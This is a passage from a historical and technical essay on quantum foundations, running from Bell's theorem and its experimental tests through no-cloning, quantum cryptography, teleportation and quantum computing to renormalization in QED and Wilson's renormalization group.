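If B and B′ are equal, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. If they differ, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair, so its average over many pairs, S, must lie between −2 and 2. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products on each pair, but if they choose their settings at random, the pairs on which they measure each product are a fair sample of all the pairs. Adding local randomness at each filter cannot move S outside this range, because an average of values between −2 and 2 also lies between −2 and 2.

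The photon rule gives a different answer. Alice's photon passes with probability 1/2, and Bob's photon then behaves as if it were polarised along her filter. If θ is the angle between the filters, the two results agree with probability cos²θ and differ with probability sin²θ. The average product is cos²θ − sin²θ, which equals cos 2θ. The conflict is greatest at these settings:

| Alice's filter | Bob's filter | Angle between them | Chance that results agree | Average product |
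|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | 0.707 |
| 0° | 67.5° | 67.5° | 14.6% | −0.707 |
| 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | 0.707 |
| 45° | 67.5° | 22.5° | 85.4% | 0.707 |

S subtracts the second product and adds the other three, so it is 4 × 0.707, or 2√2 (about 2.83).

The same finding can be described as a game. When the settings are 0° and 67.5°, Alice and Bob win a round if their results differ. At the other three combinations of settings, they win if their results agree. If every photon has fixed results, they can win at most 75% of rounds. For example, if every photon passes at every setting, they win at three of the four combinations and lose at the fourth. With entangled photons, they win 85.4% of rounds.

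A measured S above 2 means that at least one assumption in the derivation is false. Pilot-wave theory gives up locality, while many supporters of other interpretations deny that a measurement nobody made has a result. Alice can't use the effect to send a message in either case, because Bob's photon passes his filter half the time whatever she does, and the correlation appears only when they compare their records.

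### How physicists received it

Almost nobody noticed the theorem at first. Freire (2006), in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, found only three papers that cited it before 1969. Bell wrote one, and the other two missed its point. Even Bohm and Louis de Broglie, who had the most obvious interest in hidden variables, were slow to see its implications. The physicist Léon Rosenfeld, a close associate of Bohr's, told Bell in 1966 that he considered the search for hidden variables "a waste of your talent".

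Clauser came across the paper as a graduate student in astrophysics at Columbia University. He hoped an experiment would prove Einstein right and overthrow quantum mechanics. Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins at Berkeley had already measured pairs of photons from calcium, but only with filters at 0° and 90° to each other, where local theories and quantum mechanics do not conflict. Shimony and Horne, in Boston, had independently reached the same conclusion as Clauser about what to measure. When they missed the deadline for announcing their plan at a conference, Shimony assured Horne that nobody else was working on anything so unconventional, but the conference programme included Clauser's proposal, as Shimony recalled in an interview quoted in AIP's *Entanglement and experiment, part 2* (2026). They then began working with him.

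Clauser later spoke of a "stigma" on any discussion of hidden variables. In Caltech's *Proving that Quantum Entanglement is Real*, he recalled his professors at Columbia telling him that testing quantum mechanics would destroy his career. Commins thought the experiment worthless, but it went ahead at Berkeley because the Nobel laureate Charles Townes supported it. Feynman told Clauser to come back once he had found an error in the predictions of quantum mechanics. While Clauser was looking for a permanent post, the head of one physics department wrote to a colleague of Shimony's to ask whether Clauser's work was "real physics". Clauser never got a university job on the strength of these experiments. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory eventually hired him to work on plasma physics, because he had at least shown he was a capable experimenter.

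The job market had collapsed in those same years, so the stigma can't be the whole explanation, and Freire says a full account would need more research. Experiences also differed. Holt met little interest at Harvard but no hostility, and when the writer David Wick asked several of the people involved whether the work had damaged their standing or job prospects, each said no. Still, Bell took the risk seriously. When the French physicist Alain Aspect brought him a plan for a better test in the mid-1970s, Bell first asked whether Aspect had a permanent position.

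### What the experiments measured

In *Experimental Test of Local Hidden-Variable Theories* (1972), Freedman and Clauser reported the first result. They lit a beam of calcium atoms with a lamp and looked for pairs of photons, one green and one violet, leaving in opposite directions. Each photon reached a filter made of ten tilted sheets of glass. They collected data for about 200 hours. With the filters 22.5° apart, the rate at which both detectors fired was 0.400 of the rate without filters, and at 67.5° it was 0.100. In a local hidden-variable theory, the two fractions can differ by at most 0.25. The measured difference was 0.300 ± 0.008, which corresponds to an S of about 2.4. Clauser had bet on Einstein at two dollars to one, and lost.

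Holt and his supervisor Francis Pipkin then got the opposite result at Harvard with mercury atoms. They trusted quantum mechanics more than their apparatus, could not find the error, and never published. Clauser repeated their experiment over 412 hours and found agreement with quantum mechanics. Edward Fry and Randall Thompson also found agreement in Texas, and needed only 80 minutes because they used a tunable laser to excite the atoms. Holt and Pipkin were right to distrust their result, but their decision not to publish it counts against Fuchs and Peres's claim that experimenters would have reported any crisis.

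Aspect and his colleagues published three experiments, done near Paris, in 1981 and 1982. One used devices that could record both possible results for each photon, so it followed the CHSH scheme directly. It gave S = 2.697 ± 0.015, where quantum mechanics predicted 2.70 for that equipment. Another addressed a gap in the earlier tests, whose filters had stayed in place long enough for some unknown signal to pass between them. Aspect could not turn a filter during a photon's 20-nanosecond flight. Instead, he used switches that sent each photon to one of two fixed filters and changed direction every 10 nanoseconds, according to Physics Today's *Physics Nobel honors foundational quantum entanglement experiments* (2022). The result again agreed with quantum mechanics.

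These switches followed a regular pattern, so a determined sceptic could say that the setting on one side was predictable at the other. Sceptics could also object that the detectors missed most of the photons (Freedman and Clauser's apparatus had registered fewer than two in a thousand) and that the detected ones might not be typical. Three groups dealt with both objections at once in 2015. Another team later used light from distant quasars to choose the settings, so that any common cause of the settings and the results would have to lie billions of years in the past. Clauser, Aspect and Anton Zeilinger, who led several of the later tests, shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics, 50 years after the first result.

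### A faster-than-light telegraph and the no-cloning theorem

One route from these questions to technology began with a mistake. In 1981 Nick Herbert, a physicist in California without a university post, proposed a way to send messages faster than light. Alice measures her photon with a filter at either 0° or 45°. If she chooses 0°, Bob's photon ends up polarised at 0° or 90°, and if she chooses 45°, it ends up at 45° or 135°. Bob cannot tell these cases apart with a single photon. But suppose he could make a thousand copies of it. He would send half to a 0° filter and half to a 45° filter. If Alice had chosen 0°, his copies would all behave alike at the 0° filter and split evenly at the other one. If she had chosen 45°, the even split would be at the 0° filter. He would know her choice at once. A laser amplifies light by producing more photons like the one that enters, so Herbert proposed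 to use a laser as the copier. (His own design used circular polarisation in place of the 45° setting, as Scientific American's *The Faster-Than-Light Telegraph That Wasn't* explains, but the logic is the same.)

Asher Peres, later the co-author of the article that said quantum theory needs no interpretation, refereed Herbert's paper. In *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name*, Peres admits that he recommended publication although he knew the paper was wrong. He could not locate the mistake and expected that finding it would lead to progress. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, found it in 1982. Their *no-cloning theorem* says that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a device copies both |0°⟩ and |90°⟩ correctly:

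|0°⟩ → |0°⟩|0°⟩ and |90°⟩ → |90°⟩|90°⟩

The Schrödinger equation is linear, so when a photon in the state a|0°⟩ + b|90°⟩ enters, the device must produce

a|0°⟩|0°⟩ + b|90°⟩|90°⟩

But two true copies would have the state

(a|0°⟩ + b|90°⟩)(a|0°⟩ + b|90°⟩) = a²|0°⟩|0°⟩ + ab|0°⟩|90°⟩ + ab|90°⟩|0°⟩ + b²|90°⟩|90°⟩

The two agree only if a or b is zero. A device built to copy one pair of perpendicular polarisations therefore fails to copy any superposition of them, so Bob learns nothing from Herbert's laser.

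The no-cloning theorem matters for security because it means an eavesdropper who intercepts a photon can't keep one copy and send on another. Historians and journalists often trace the theorem to Herbert, and Kaiser has argued that it grew out of the efforts of Herbert's circle in Berkeley to explain telepathy with entanglement. But Ortigoso (2018), in *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*, found a complete proof from 1970 by James Park. Park proved the result only as a step in an argument about whether a measurement can ever leave a system undisturbed, and he mentioned it in neither his abstract nor his conclusions. By 2018 other papers had cited his article 11 times, but none had referred to the proof. His case shows that a foundational result can go unused until someone has a reason to want it. It doesn't show that people with practical aims found the theorem first, because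 Park's question was as foundational as Bell's.

Stephen Wiesner had such a reason at about the same time. He proposed banknotes containing quantum particles in states known only to the bank, so that a forger could not duplicate them. He assumed without proof that copying was impossible. A computer science journal rejected his paper around 1970 because its readers would not have understood the physics, and the paper was not published until 1983.

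### Secret keys

Wiesner's idea led to the first method of *quantum key distribution*, in which two people, Alice and Bob, create a shared random string of digits for encrypting messages. Charles Bennett, who had heard the idea from Wiesner, and Gilles Brassard published the method in 1984. Alice sends single photons, each polarised at random at 0°, 45°, 90° or 135°. Bob measures each one with a device set at random to distinguish either 0° from 90° or 45° from 135°. Afterwards they announce which pair of angles they used for each photon, but not the results, and keep the cases where the pairs match. An eavesdropper who intercepts every photon has to guess the pair each time. She guesses wrong half the time, and Bob's result is then random, so she causes errors in about a quarter of the digits they keep. Alice and Bob compare a sample of their digits and discard the key if they find too many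 errors. The method uses no entanglement and doesn't depend on Bell's theorem.

Artur Ekert found a different method in 1991 by thinking about Bell's theorem. A source sends one photon of each entangled pair to Alice and the other to Bob, who measure at angles they choose at random. When they choose the same angle, their results agree and become digits of the key. They use results from other angles to calculate S. If an eavesdropper had measured the photons on the way, or had prepared them so that she knew the results, each photon would have arrived with its results already fixed, and S could not exceed 2. If S is close to 2.83, Alice and Bob know that nobody else could have known their results, because the results did not exist until they measured the photons.

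Ekert's method led to a stronger form of security. Bennett and Brassard's users have to trust that their equipment works as the manufacturer claims. In *Why Physics Needs Quantum Foundations*, Hardy and Spekkens (2010) point out that a test based on Bell's theorem can establish security even if the eavesdropper built the devices, as long as no signal travels faster than light. This is possible because users calculate S from their own records, and the argument about fixed results applies to any machine. Bell's theorem is therefore part of the technology itself, since users compare S with Bell's limit of 2 to decide whether a key is safe.

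### Teleportation

*Quantum teleportation* transfers an unknown quantum state from one place to another without sending the particle that carries it. It also came from a foundational question, though indirectly. Wootters wrote his doctoral thesis on why the probabilities in quantum mechanics are the squares of coefficients, which led him to study how well an unknown state can be identified from many samples. In 1989 he and Peres began studying whether measuring two particles together gives more information than measuring each separately, and their calculations indicated that it does. Bennett heard Wootters talk about this in 1992 and asked whether two people far apart could learn as much if they shared an entangled pair. Bennett, Wootters, Peres and three others found the answer, teleportation, within days, according to Hardy and Spekkens.

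Alice has a photon in an unknown state a|0°⟩ + b|90°⟩, and she and Bob each hold one photon of an entangled pair. She makes a joint measurement on her two photons. It has four possible results, each with probability 1/4, and it asks only how the two photons are related, so she learns nothing about a or b. Depending on the result, Bob's photon is left in one of these states:

- a|0°⟩ + b|90°⟩
- a|0°⟩ − b|90°⟩
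- b|0°⟩ + a|90°⟩
- b|0°⟩ − a|90°⟩

Alice tells Bob by telephone which result she got. Depending on the result, he does nothing, reverses a sign, swaps the two polarisations, or does both the reversal and the swap. His photon then has exactly the state hers had at the start, and hers no longer has it, as the no-cloning theorem requires. Bob can't tell which correction to make until her call arrives, so no usable information has travelled faster than light.

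Two groups demonstrated this in 1997. A related procedure can entangle two particles that have never interacted, which is useful for linking distant quantum devices. The more lasting effect was that physicists, who had studied entanglement as a puzzle, began to treat it as a resource they could produce, measure and use up.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which are systems with two basis states, such as a photon's |0°⟩ and |90°⟩. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) gave the first general description of such a machine. He began with a conjecture Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made in the 1930s, that one simple type of machine can compute anything people would naturally regard as computable. He restated this as a principle of physics, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any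 finite physical system. Turing's machine does not satisfy the principle, so Deutsch designed a quantum machine that he argued was compatible with it.

He also showed that a quantum computer could do some tasks faster than an ordinary one. In a simplified version of his example, a function f takes the input 0 or 1 and gives the output 0 or 1, and the task is to find out whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. An ordinary computer has to calculate f twice. A quantum computer can start with a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and run one calculation that reverses the sign of each term for which f is 1. If the two values are equal, both terms have the same sign and the state is unchanged, apart from an overall sign that has no effect. If they differ, the state becomes (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, again apart from an overall sign. For a photon, these two states are polarisations of 45° and 135°, which a single filter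 can distinguish. One calculation is therefore enough to find out whether f(0) and f(1) are equal, though it doesn't reveal either value.

Deutsch believed in Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation and thought the extra computation took place in parallel worlds. He wrote that the explanation "places an intolerable strain" on every other interpretation. Many worlds remains a minority view, but the calculation above uses only the ordinary formalism, so supporters of any interpretation get the same answer. Still, many worlds helped Deutsch look for tasks at which a quantum machine would do better, when most others in the field were thinking about the limits that quantum mechanics imposes.

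Others approached quantum computing without many worlds. Paul Benioff had described a computer that runs on quantum rules in 1982, though Deutsch pointed out that an ordinary machine could perfectly simulate everything it did. Feynman started from a practical difficulty in the same year. The state of n two-level particles has 2ⁿ coefficients, so for 300 particles a computer would have to store more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. He suggested using one quantum system to simulate another. Deutsch thought this came closer to a true quantum computer but did not count it as one, because the user would have to build new physical laws into the simulator for each problem instead of loading a program. Feynman's paper also involved foundational questions, since it used a version of Bell's argument, without mentioning Bell, to show that an ordinary computer using only local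 random processes cannot reproduce quantum correlations.

Governments and companies began to pay attention because of a result from computer science. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently and so break widely used encryption. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For large numbers, finding the period is the step that takes an ordinary computer too long. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for many powers in superposition and then make the terms interfere, so that the measurement gives information about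 the period. Shor needed number theory and earlier work by computer scientists on what quantum machines can do efficiently, but he did not need a view about what a quantum state is.

### Did anyone need an interpretation?

Hardy and Spekkens use this history to argue that "thinking about foundations pays off in the long run", and they propose replacing Mermin's slogan with "Shut up and contemplate!" Their three examples are Bell's work on hidden variables, which led to Ekert's keys; Wootters's question about probabilities, which led to teleportation; and Deutsch's interest in many worlds. The individual links are well documented, but the general argument is weaker because they chose cases that succeeded. They did not count the foundational papers that led nowhere or compare the field's record with that of other kinds of research. Both also worked in quantum foundations and were explaining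 why physics needs their field. They do acknowledge that Bennett and Brassard had a working method of key distribution seven years before Ekert.

The people in this history also disagreed about interpretation. Clauser hoped to prove Einstein right, Deutsch believed in many worlds, and Peres thought the theory needed no interpretation. Yet Peres helped discover teleportation and approved the paper that led others to the no-cloning theorem. All the results follow from the formalism, and none required a particular interpretation. These people shared a habit of asking what the formalism allows and forbids, even when no experiment or product required an answer. Hardy and Spekkens argue that progress has come both from people who wanted a picture of reality and from people who thought only about procedures and results.

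Interpretation played a larger role in Bell's case. He reached his theorem by studying Bohm's rival theory and noticing that it was not local. Someone who accepted Dirac's or Feynman's advice would have had no reason to study it, since it made the same predictions as the standard theory. A fully worked-out alternative was useful even to people who did not believe it, because it showed which features of the standard theory were optional.

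Pragmatic physicists would probably have arrived at quantum computing later anyway. Chemists and materials scientists face Feynman's difficulty with simulating quantum systems every day, and it would have become more obvious as ordinary computers grew more powerful. Bennett and Brassard's cryptography also seems likely to have appeared, since it began with the wish to make unforgeable money. It is harder to see how anyone would have found Ekert's test without Bell's theorem, or why anyone would have proved that theorem without an interest in hidden variables.

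The delays also count against the pragmatists. Physicists had all the mathematics for the no-cloning theorem and Bell's inequality by the early 1930s, and both proofs fit on a page. Peres wondered why nobody had discovered no-cloning 50 years earlier. Thousands of people used the formalism daily, but their calculations for atoms and solids gave them no reason to look for either theorem. But proving the theorems earlier might not have made them useful any sooner. Cheap lasers, single-photon detectors and computational complexity theory all came after 1950, and laboratories developed most of the equipment for other purposes. Fry obtained funding for his test of Bell's theorem partly by listing the conventional measurements that the same apparatus could make.

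Bub (2023), in *How Can It Be Like That?*, a review of three books on this history, writes that applications in cryptography and computing finally changed the status of foundational research from "philosophy" to "real physics". The field gained much of its respectability after it had produced something useful, so physicists' low opinion of it in 1970 was a poor guide to its value.

### What the technology delivers in 2026

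Quantum key distribution is the older product, and companies were already selling systems by 2010. The Chinese satellite Micius has since distributed entangled photons to ground stations more than a thousand kilometres apart. Clauser says that the satellite's layout is almost identical to that of his 1972 experiment and that it uses the CHSH inequality to check that the entanglement has survived. But key distribution remains specialised, and it needs dedicated optical equipment and a separate way for users to confirm each other's identity. Most organisations worried about quantum computers are instead adopting new cryptographic algorithms that run on ordinary hardware.

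Quantum computers can now outperform ordinary computers, though mainly on tasks chosen to demonstrate this. In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced calculations that the leading classical simulation methods could not do, along with a way to check that the results were accurate (IBM, 2026). The paper's title, "Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity" (quoted in Davison, 2026, *Researchers achieve quantum advantage*), describes the kind of task involved, which is drawing samples from the output of quantum programs that are difficult to simulate.

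Useful programs need far more operations, and physical qubits make too many errors to run them. Engineers therefore combine several physical qubits into one *logical qubit*, whose errors they can detect and correct. The no-cloning theorem prevents them from keeping spare copies of a state, so they spread it over an entangled group. In November 2026, *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reported a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. In the same month, Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase described trials of algorithms for optimisation and for solving equations. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the largest optimisation trial used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, and the researchers said they had not established fault tolerance for the whole computation. For comparison, Craig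 Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA encryption key would take somewhat less than a million physical qubits. Commercial value is still a goal, as the title *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (Vellante, 2026) indicates.

Even where foundational work clearly proved useful, the wait was long. Ekert's method came 56 years after the EPR paper and 27 years after Bell's theorem. Industry is still looking for profitable uses of the quantum computer that Deutsch described 41 years ago. No employer planning for a return would have paid for the early work, and on the whole none did. CERN employed Bell to work on particle physics and accelerators, and he wrote the paper on his theorem while on leave.

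## Renormalization: a recipe that worked for decades before it was explained

In quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of electrons and light, even simple calculations gave infinite results. In the late 1940s, physicists found a recipe, *renormalization*, that produces finite predictions, and these agreed with experiment to many decimal places. But they could not explain why the recipe was legitimate. Kenneth Wilson, a physicist at Cornell University, supplied most of the explanation in the early 1970s, and it proved more useful in other parts of physics than in QED.

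### Why the answers were infinite

An electron has an electric field, and the field acts back on the electron. In QED, this happens when the electron emits a photon and reabsorbs it. The photon can have any momentum, so calculating the effect on the electron's mass means adding up contributions from every momentum, however large. Large momenta correspond to short distances, and QED has no shortest distance. Its fields interact at single points in space and time, which the physicist Frank Wilczek (1999) counts among the core ideas of quantum field theory, the framework to which QED belongs. The contributions from large momenta shrink so slowly that the total is infinite.

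Wilson (1982) describes the problem in his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*. The equations of QED contain a "bare" mass and a "bare" charge, which belong to an imaginary electron that does not interact with the electromagnetic field. Physicists calculate the measured mass and charge by adding a series of corrections to these bare values. In the 1930s they found that the corrections were all infinite, and many concluded that QED must break down at energies of around 100 million electronvolts, about 200 times the energy contained in an electron's mass.

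### Absorbing the cutoff

A made-up example shows how renormalization deals with this. Suppose a theory predicts that an experiment at energy E has the result

F(E) = b + c ∫₀^Λ dk/(k + E) = b + c ln[(Λ + E)/E]

where b is a bare constant that nobody can measure directly, c is a known number and k is the photon's momentum. The symbol Λ stands for a *cutoff*, a momentum at which the physicist stops adding. The theory itself has no such limit, so Λ ought to be infinite, but then F is infinite too.

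The difference between the results at two energies is better behaved:

F(E₁) − F(E₂) = c ln(E₂/E₁) + c ln[(Λ + E₁)/(Λ + E₂)]

As Λ grows, the last term goes to zero and the first stays the same. One measurement is therefore enough to predict the others. Let c be 0.1, and suppose experimenters find F = 2 at energy 1. For each cutoff, a theorist can choose the b that reproduces this result and then calculate F at energy 10:

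| Cutoff Λ | b that gives F(1) = 2 | Prediction for F(10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3091 | 1.7706 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6184 | 1.7697 |
| 10¹² | −0.7631 | 1.7697 |

The bare constant tends to minus infinity, but the prediction hardly changes. In QED, physicists do the same with two constants. They cut the calculation off, choose the bare mass and charge that reproduce the measured ones, and let the cutoff grow. Freeman Dyson showed that this procedure, together with a rescaling of the fields, makes every term in the series for any other quantity finite.

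The first success came in 1947, when Willis Lamb measured a small gap between two energy levels of hydrogen. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Feynman recalled that his colleague Hans Bethe, who believed in working out any good experimental number from theory, calculated the gap on a train from Ithaca to Schenectady. In the theory, each level had an infinite energy, but Bethe expected the difference to be finite if he used the electron's measured mass. His result still diverged, but he guessed this was because he had left out relativity, and he estimated the gap at about 1,000 megahertz, close to Lamb's measurement. A relativistic calculation in *The Electromagnetic Shift of Energy Levels* (1949) gave 1,051 megahertz.

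### The electron's magnetism

An electron is also a tiny magnet. In the units physicists use, Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron makes its strength exactly 1. Measurements in 1947 gave slightly more. In a letter written that December and published in 1948, Schwinger, in *On Quantum-Electrodynamics and the Magnetic Moment of the Electron*, calculated the excess as

α/2π ≈ 0.00116

where α, the *fine-structure constant*, measures the strength of the electromagnetic force and is about 1/137. His figure was 0.001162, and the best measurement was 0.00118 ± 0.00003.

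Schwinger assumed that QED would need revision at very high energies, and he wanted to separate the calculations that depend on those energies from the ones physicists could trust. He treated the electron's mass as the sum of a mechanical part and an electromagnetic part, and only the total can be measured. But he noticed that his derivation relied on the electromagnetic part being a small correction, even though it was infinite in the theory.

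Later theorists extended his calculation. Each further term contains one more power of α and requires far more diagrams, the drawings Feynman invented to keep track of the ways in which electrons and photons can interact. Wittig (2025), in *Lepton anomalous magnetic moments*, lists what each order adds to the excess:

| Order | Diagrams | Contribution, in units of 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Schwinger) | 1 | 1,161,409,731.859 |
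| 2 | 7 | −1,772,302.246 |
| 3 | 72 | 14,804.110 |
| 4 | 891 | −55.641 |
| 5 | 12,672 | 0.398 |
| Total | | 1,159,652,178.480 |

The measured value in the same units is 1,159,652,180.59 ± 0.13. Small contributions from the strong and weak nuclear forces account for most of the difference. Fan, Myers and colleagues made the measurement by holding a single electron in a magnetic field and cooling it to its lowest energy states (*Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, 2022). Their uncertainty for the electron's whole magnetic strength was 0.13 parts in 10¹². According to *Cavity Control of a Single-Electron Quantum Cyclotron* (2010), the uncertainty was 3,500 parts in 10¹² at the end of an early series of experiments in Michigan and 4 parts in 10¹² in 1987.

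Theory and experiment agree to about one part in 10¹², which is like knowing the distance to the Moon to within half a millimetre. The comparison can't yet be sharper because the prediction requires a value for α, and the two best measurements of it, with rubidium and caesium atoms, disagree by 5.5 standard deviations. Wittig reports that this disagreement was still unresolved in 2025.

Two groups of theorists also got different results for the fifth-order diagrams without extra electron loops. Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, split the calculation into 389 parts and compared them one by one. No single part was clearly wrong, but small differences had added up across 98 parts with a common structure. The team recalculated those parts with more computing, and the two results now agree. Nobody has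 yet calculated the sixth order, which has about 120,000 diagrams.

### Dirac, Feynman and Dyson object

Dirac was content in 1930 to leave the photon undescribed, but he was dissatisfied with renormalization. In *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature* (1963), he divided the difficulties of quantum theory into two classes. "Class One" difficulties concern the picture behind the rules, and he still thought physicists need not worry about them. "Class Two" difficulties arise where the rules give no sensible result, and he considered these the serious ones.

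Dirac wrote that replacing the bare mass with the measured mass would be quite correct if the difference between them were small, or at least finite. But it was infinite, and mathematicians had failed in every attempt to make the procedure sound. Physicists had always used careless mathematics, but until then someone had always been able to tidy it up afterwards. Dirac suspected that the agreement with experiment was "a fluke", like the success of Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, which gave the right energies for hydrogen although electrons do not move in Bohr's orbits. He never changed his mind. In a 1977 talk quoted in STFC's *A Memoir from Dirac* (2021), he said the only sensible conclusion was that QED is "a bad theory", and in the interview *Dirac in 1982* he called renormalization a set of "working rules".

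Bohr's model failed as soon as physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron. QED has since passed tests at four further orders of perturbation theory, any of which it could have failed, so it is now very hard to believe that its success is a fluke. But Dirac's objection was to the logic of renormalization, and it did not depend on how well the predictions matched experiment.

Feynman, who had helped invent the recipe, worried about probabilities. To get finite answers, he had smeared out the interaction between charges over a small width, which acted as a cutoff. The final results did not depend on the width as long as it was small. But while the width was greater than zero, the probabilities of an experiment's possible outcomes did not add up to exactly 100%. The error seemed to vanish as he shrank the width, but he couldn't prove that it did, and he suspected that it would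 return at very high orders or for stronger forces. In 1965 he told an audience that renormalization was probably a way "to sweep the difficulties of the divergences of electrodynamics under the rug", but said he was not sure. He also thought he was lucky to have published without waiting to settle the point, because nobody had settled it by then.

Dyson found a problem with the series as a whole. Renormalization makes each term finite, but infinitely many finite terms can still add up to infinity. He recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he had been working on a proof that the series converges when, in the summer of 1951, he suddenly found a simple argument that it diverges. *Divergence of Perturbation Theory in Quantum Electrodynamics* (Dyson, 1952) sets out the argument in two pages.

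The series is in powers of e², the square of the electron's charge. If a power series converges for some positive value of e², it also converges for small negative values. A negative e² describes an imaginary world in which like charges attract. In that world, pairs of electrons and positrons (the electron's positively charged counterpart) could appear out of empty space, with the electrons collecting in one region and the positrons in another. Making N pairs takes energy in proportion to N, but the attraction within each group releases energy in proportion to about N², so for a large enough N the process releases more energy than it takes. Empty space would therefore be unstable and would eventually explode into particles. No calculation could give a well-defined answer there, so the series can't converge for negative e², which means it can't converge for positive e² either.

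Dyson admitted that the argument lacked rigour and stressed that its conclusion made no practical difference. He estimated that the terms shrink until roughly the 137th and then grow. In a simple series with this property, the nth term is n/137 times the term before it, and the smallest term is around 10⁻⁵⁸ of the first. Stopping near that term gives an excellent approximation, even though the full series diverges.

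If the series does not define the exact answer, something else must, and Dyson saw two possibilities. Mathematicians might find a way to get exact answers from the existing theory without a power series, or QED might be only a "half-theory" that needs new physics to complete it. He found the second attractive because it left room for nuclear phenomena that nobody could yet explain. Blum (2026), a historian and philosopher of physics, traces the long debate over whether renormalized field theory is mathematically consistent back to this failure of the series.

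### Wilson's explanation

Wilson approached the problem by asking a philosophical-sounding question, "what is a field theory". As a student he had sworn to choose a subject that would take him at least five years to produce anything worth writing about, and he found that he could get jobs without publishing much. He decided that a computer with enough power should be able to solve any correctly formulated field theory to any accuracy. That required a finite cutoff from the start. He then found that his ideas also applied to a problem about magnets.

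A magnet loses its magnetism when heated to its *Curie temperature*, T_c. Just below that temperature, the magnetism is proportional to (T_c − T)^β. Experiments give a β near 1/3, but Lev Landau's theory, which treats the magnet as a smooth material, gives 1/2. This approximation works when only atomic-scale fluctuations matter, but at a *critical point*, such as the Curie temperature, fluctuations occur at every size. Water also has a critical point, at a pressure of 218 atmospheres, where liquid and steam become indistinguishable. Drops and bubbles of all sizes mix there, and the fluid turns milky.

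Wilson's method, the *renormalization group*, deals with one scale at a time, starting with the smallest. A row of atomic magnets, each pointing up or down, shows the basic step. Suppose that each magnet points the same way as the next one 95% of the time, and that we ignore every second magnet. Two neighbours among the remaining magnets point the same way if both match the ignored magnet between them or both oppose it, which has a probability of 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. The remaining magnets therefore form the same kind of row, with 90.5% in place of 95%. Repeating the step gives 82.8%, 71.5%, 59.3% and 51.7%. Someone who could see only every 32nd magnet could predict their behaviour from the last figure alone, without knowing that the magnets in between existed.

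In two or three dimensions, leaving out magnets creates new links between more distant ones, and in principle the theorist must track infinitely many numbers. Wilson realised that these can be ranked by importance, and that a finite number is enough for any given accuracy. He later checked this numerically on a two-dimensional model, keeping 418 of them, and confirmed that the links with the shortest range matter most. He also found that at the critical temperature the description settles into a form that further steps no longer change, which he called a *fixed point*. Materials with very different atoms can reach the same fixed point, which explains why liquids, magnets and alloys have the same exponents. Some physicists now hope to find a similar simplification in large neural networks.

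The same reasoning applies to the electron. A physicist can start with photons up to some very high momentum and average over the highest ones first. In the resulting description, the electron has a slightly different mass and charge, and the other effects of the omitted photons are tiny as long as the experiment's energy is far below the cutoff. In the made-up example, lowering the cutoff from a million to a thousand likewise changes b from 0.6184 to 1.3091 but changes the prediction for F(10) by only 0.0009.

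Almost everything that short distances contribute to an ordinary experiment is already included in the measured mass and charge, so physicists can legitimately use those values in the calculation and ignore the bare ones. The infinities appear only if one assumes QED holds down to zero distance, which Schwinger had never believed. The philosophy paper *Percolation* describes how the renormalization group at first looked like a "rather ad hoc" way of subtracting infinities. But in Wilson's version, physicists would have to adjust the mass and charge even if every number in the theory were finite.

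Parts of Wilson's approach were older. In 1954 Murray Gell-Mann and Francis Low had shown that the electron's effective charge depends on the distance at which it is measured, and in 1966 Leo Kadanoff had suggested treating each block of atomic magnets as a single magnet. Wilson credited both ideas. He had tried for years to make such schemes work with one or two parameters, and succeeded only when he allowed any number of parameters and asked which ones mattered.

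### What the explanation made possible

Physicists could now calculate *critical exponents* such as β. Another exponent, ν, describes how far the alignment of one atomic magnet influences others near the Curie temperature. Landau's theory gives ν = 1/2, while experiments give about 2/3. The simplest version of Wilson's calculation gives 0.6, and longer versions give precise values. Physics Today's *Wilson wins Nobel prize for theory of critical phenomena* (1982) reported that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited both the description of critical points and the methods for calculating these numbers when it gave Wilson the 1982 Nobel Prize.

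The explanation also changed what physicists expect of a theory. An *effective theory* describes a limited range of distances or energies, and physicists can estimate how large its errors will be near the limits of that range. For example, Wittig explains that an undiscovered particle of mass M would normally change the magnetism of a particle of mass m by an amount proportional to (m/M)². If M is 1,000 times the mass of a proton, this ratio is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ for an electron, so Schwinger could calculate the electron's magnetism without knowing what heavier particles exist. The ratio is 40,000 times larger for the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, so physicists looking for new particles study muons. Dyson had a similar idea in a 1952 *Physics Today* article, where he sorted physical theories into compartments, including one for everything between the size of an atomic nucleus and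 that of a massive star. Wilson's method showed why such compartments can be nearly independent.

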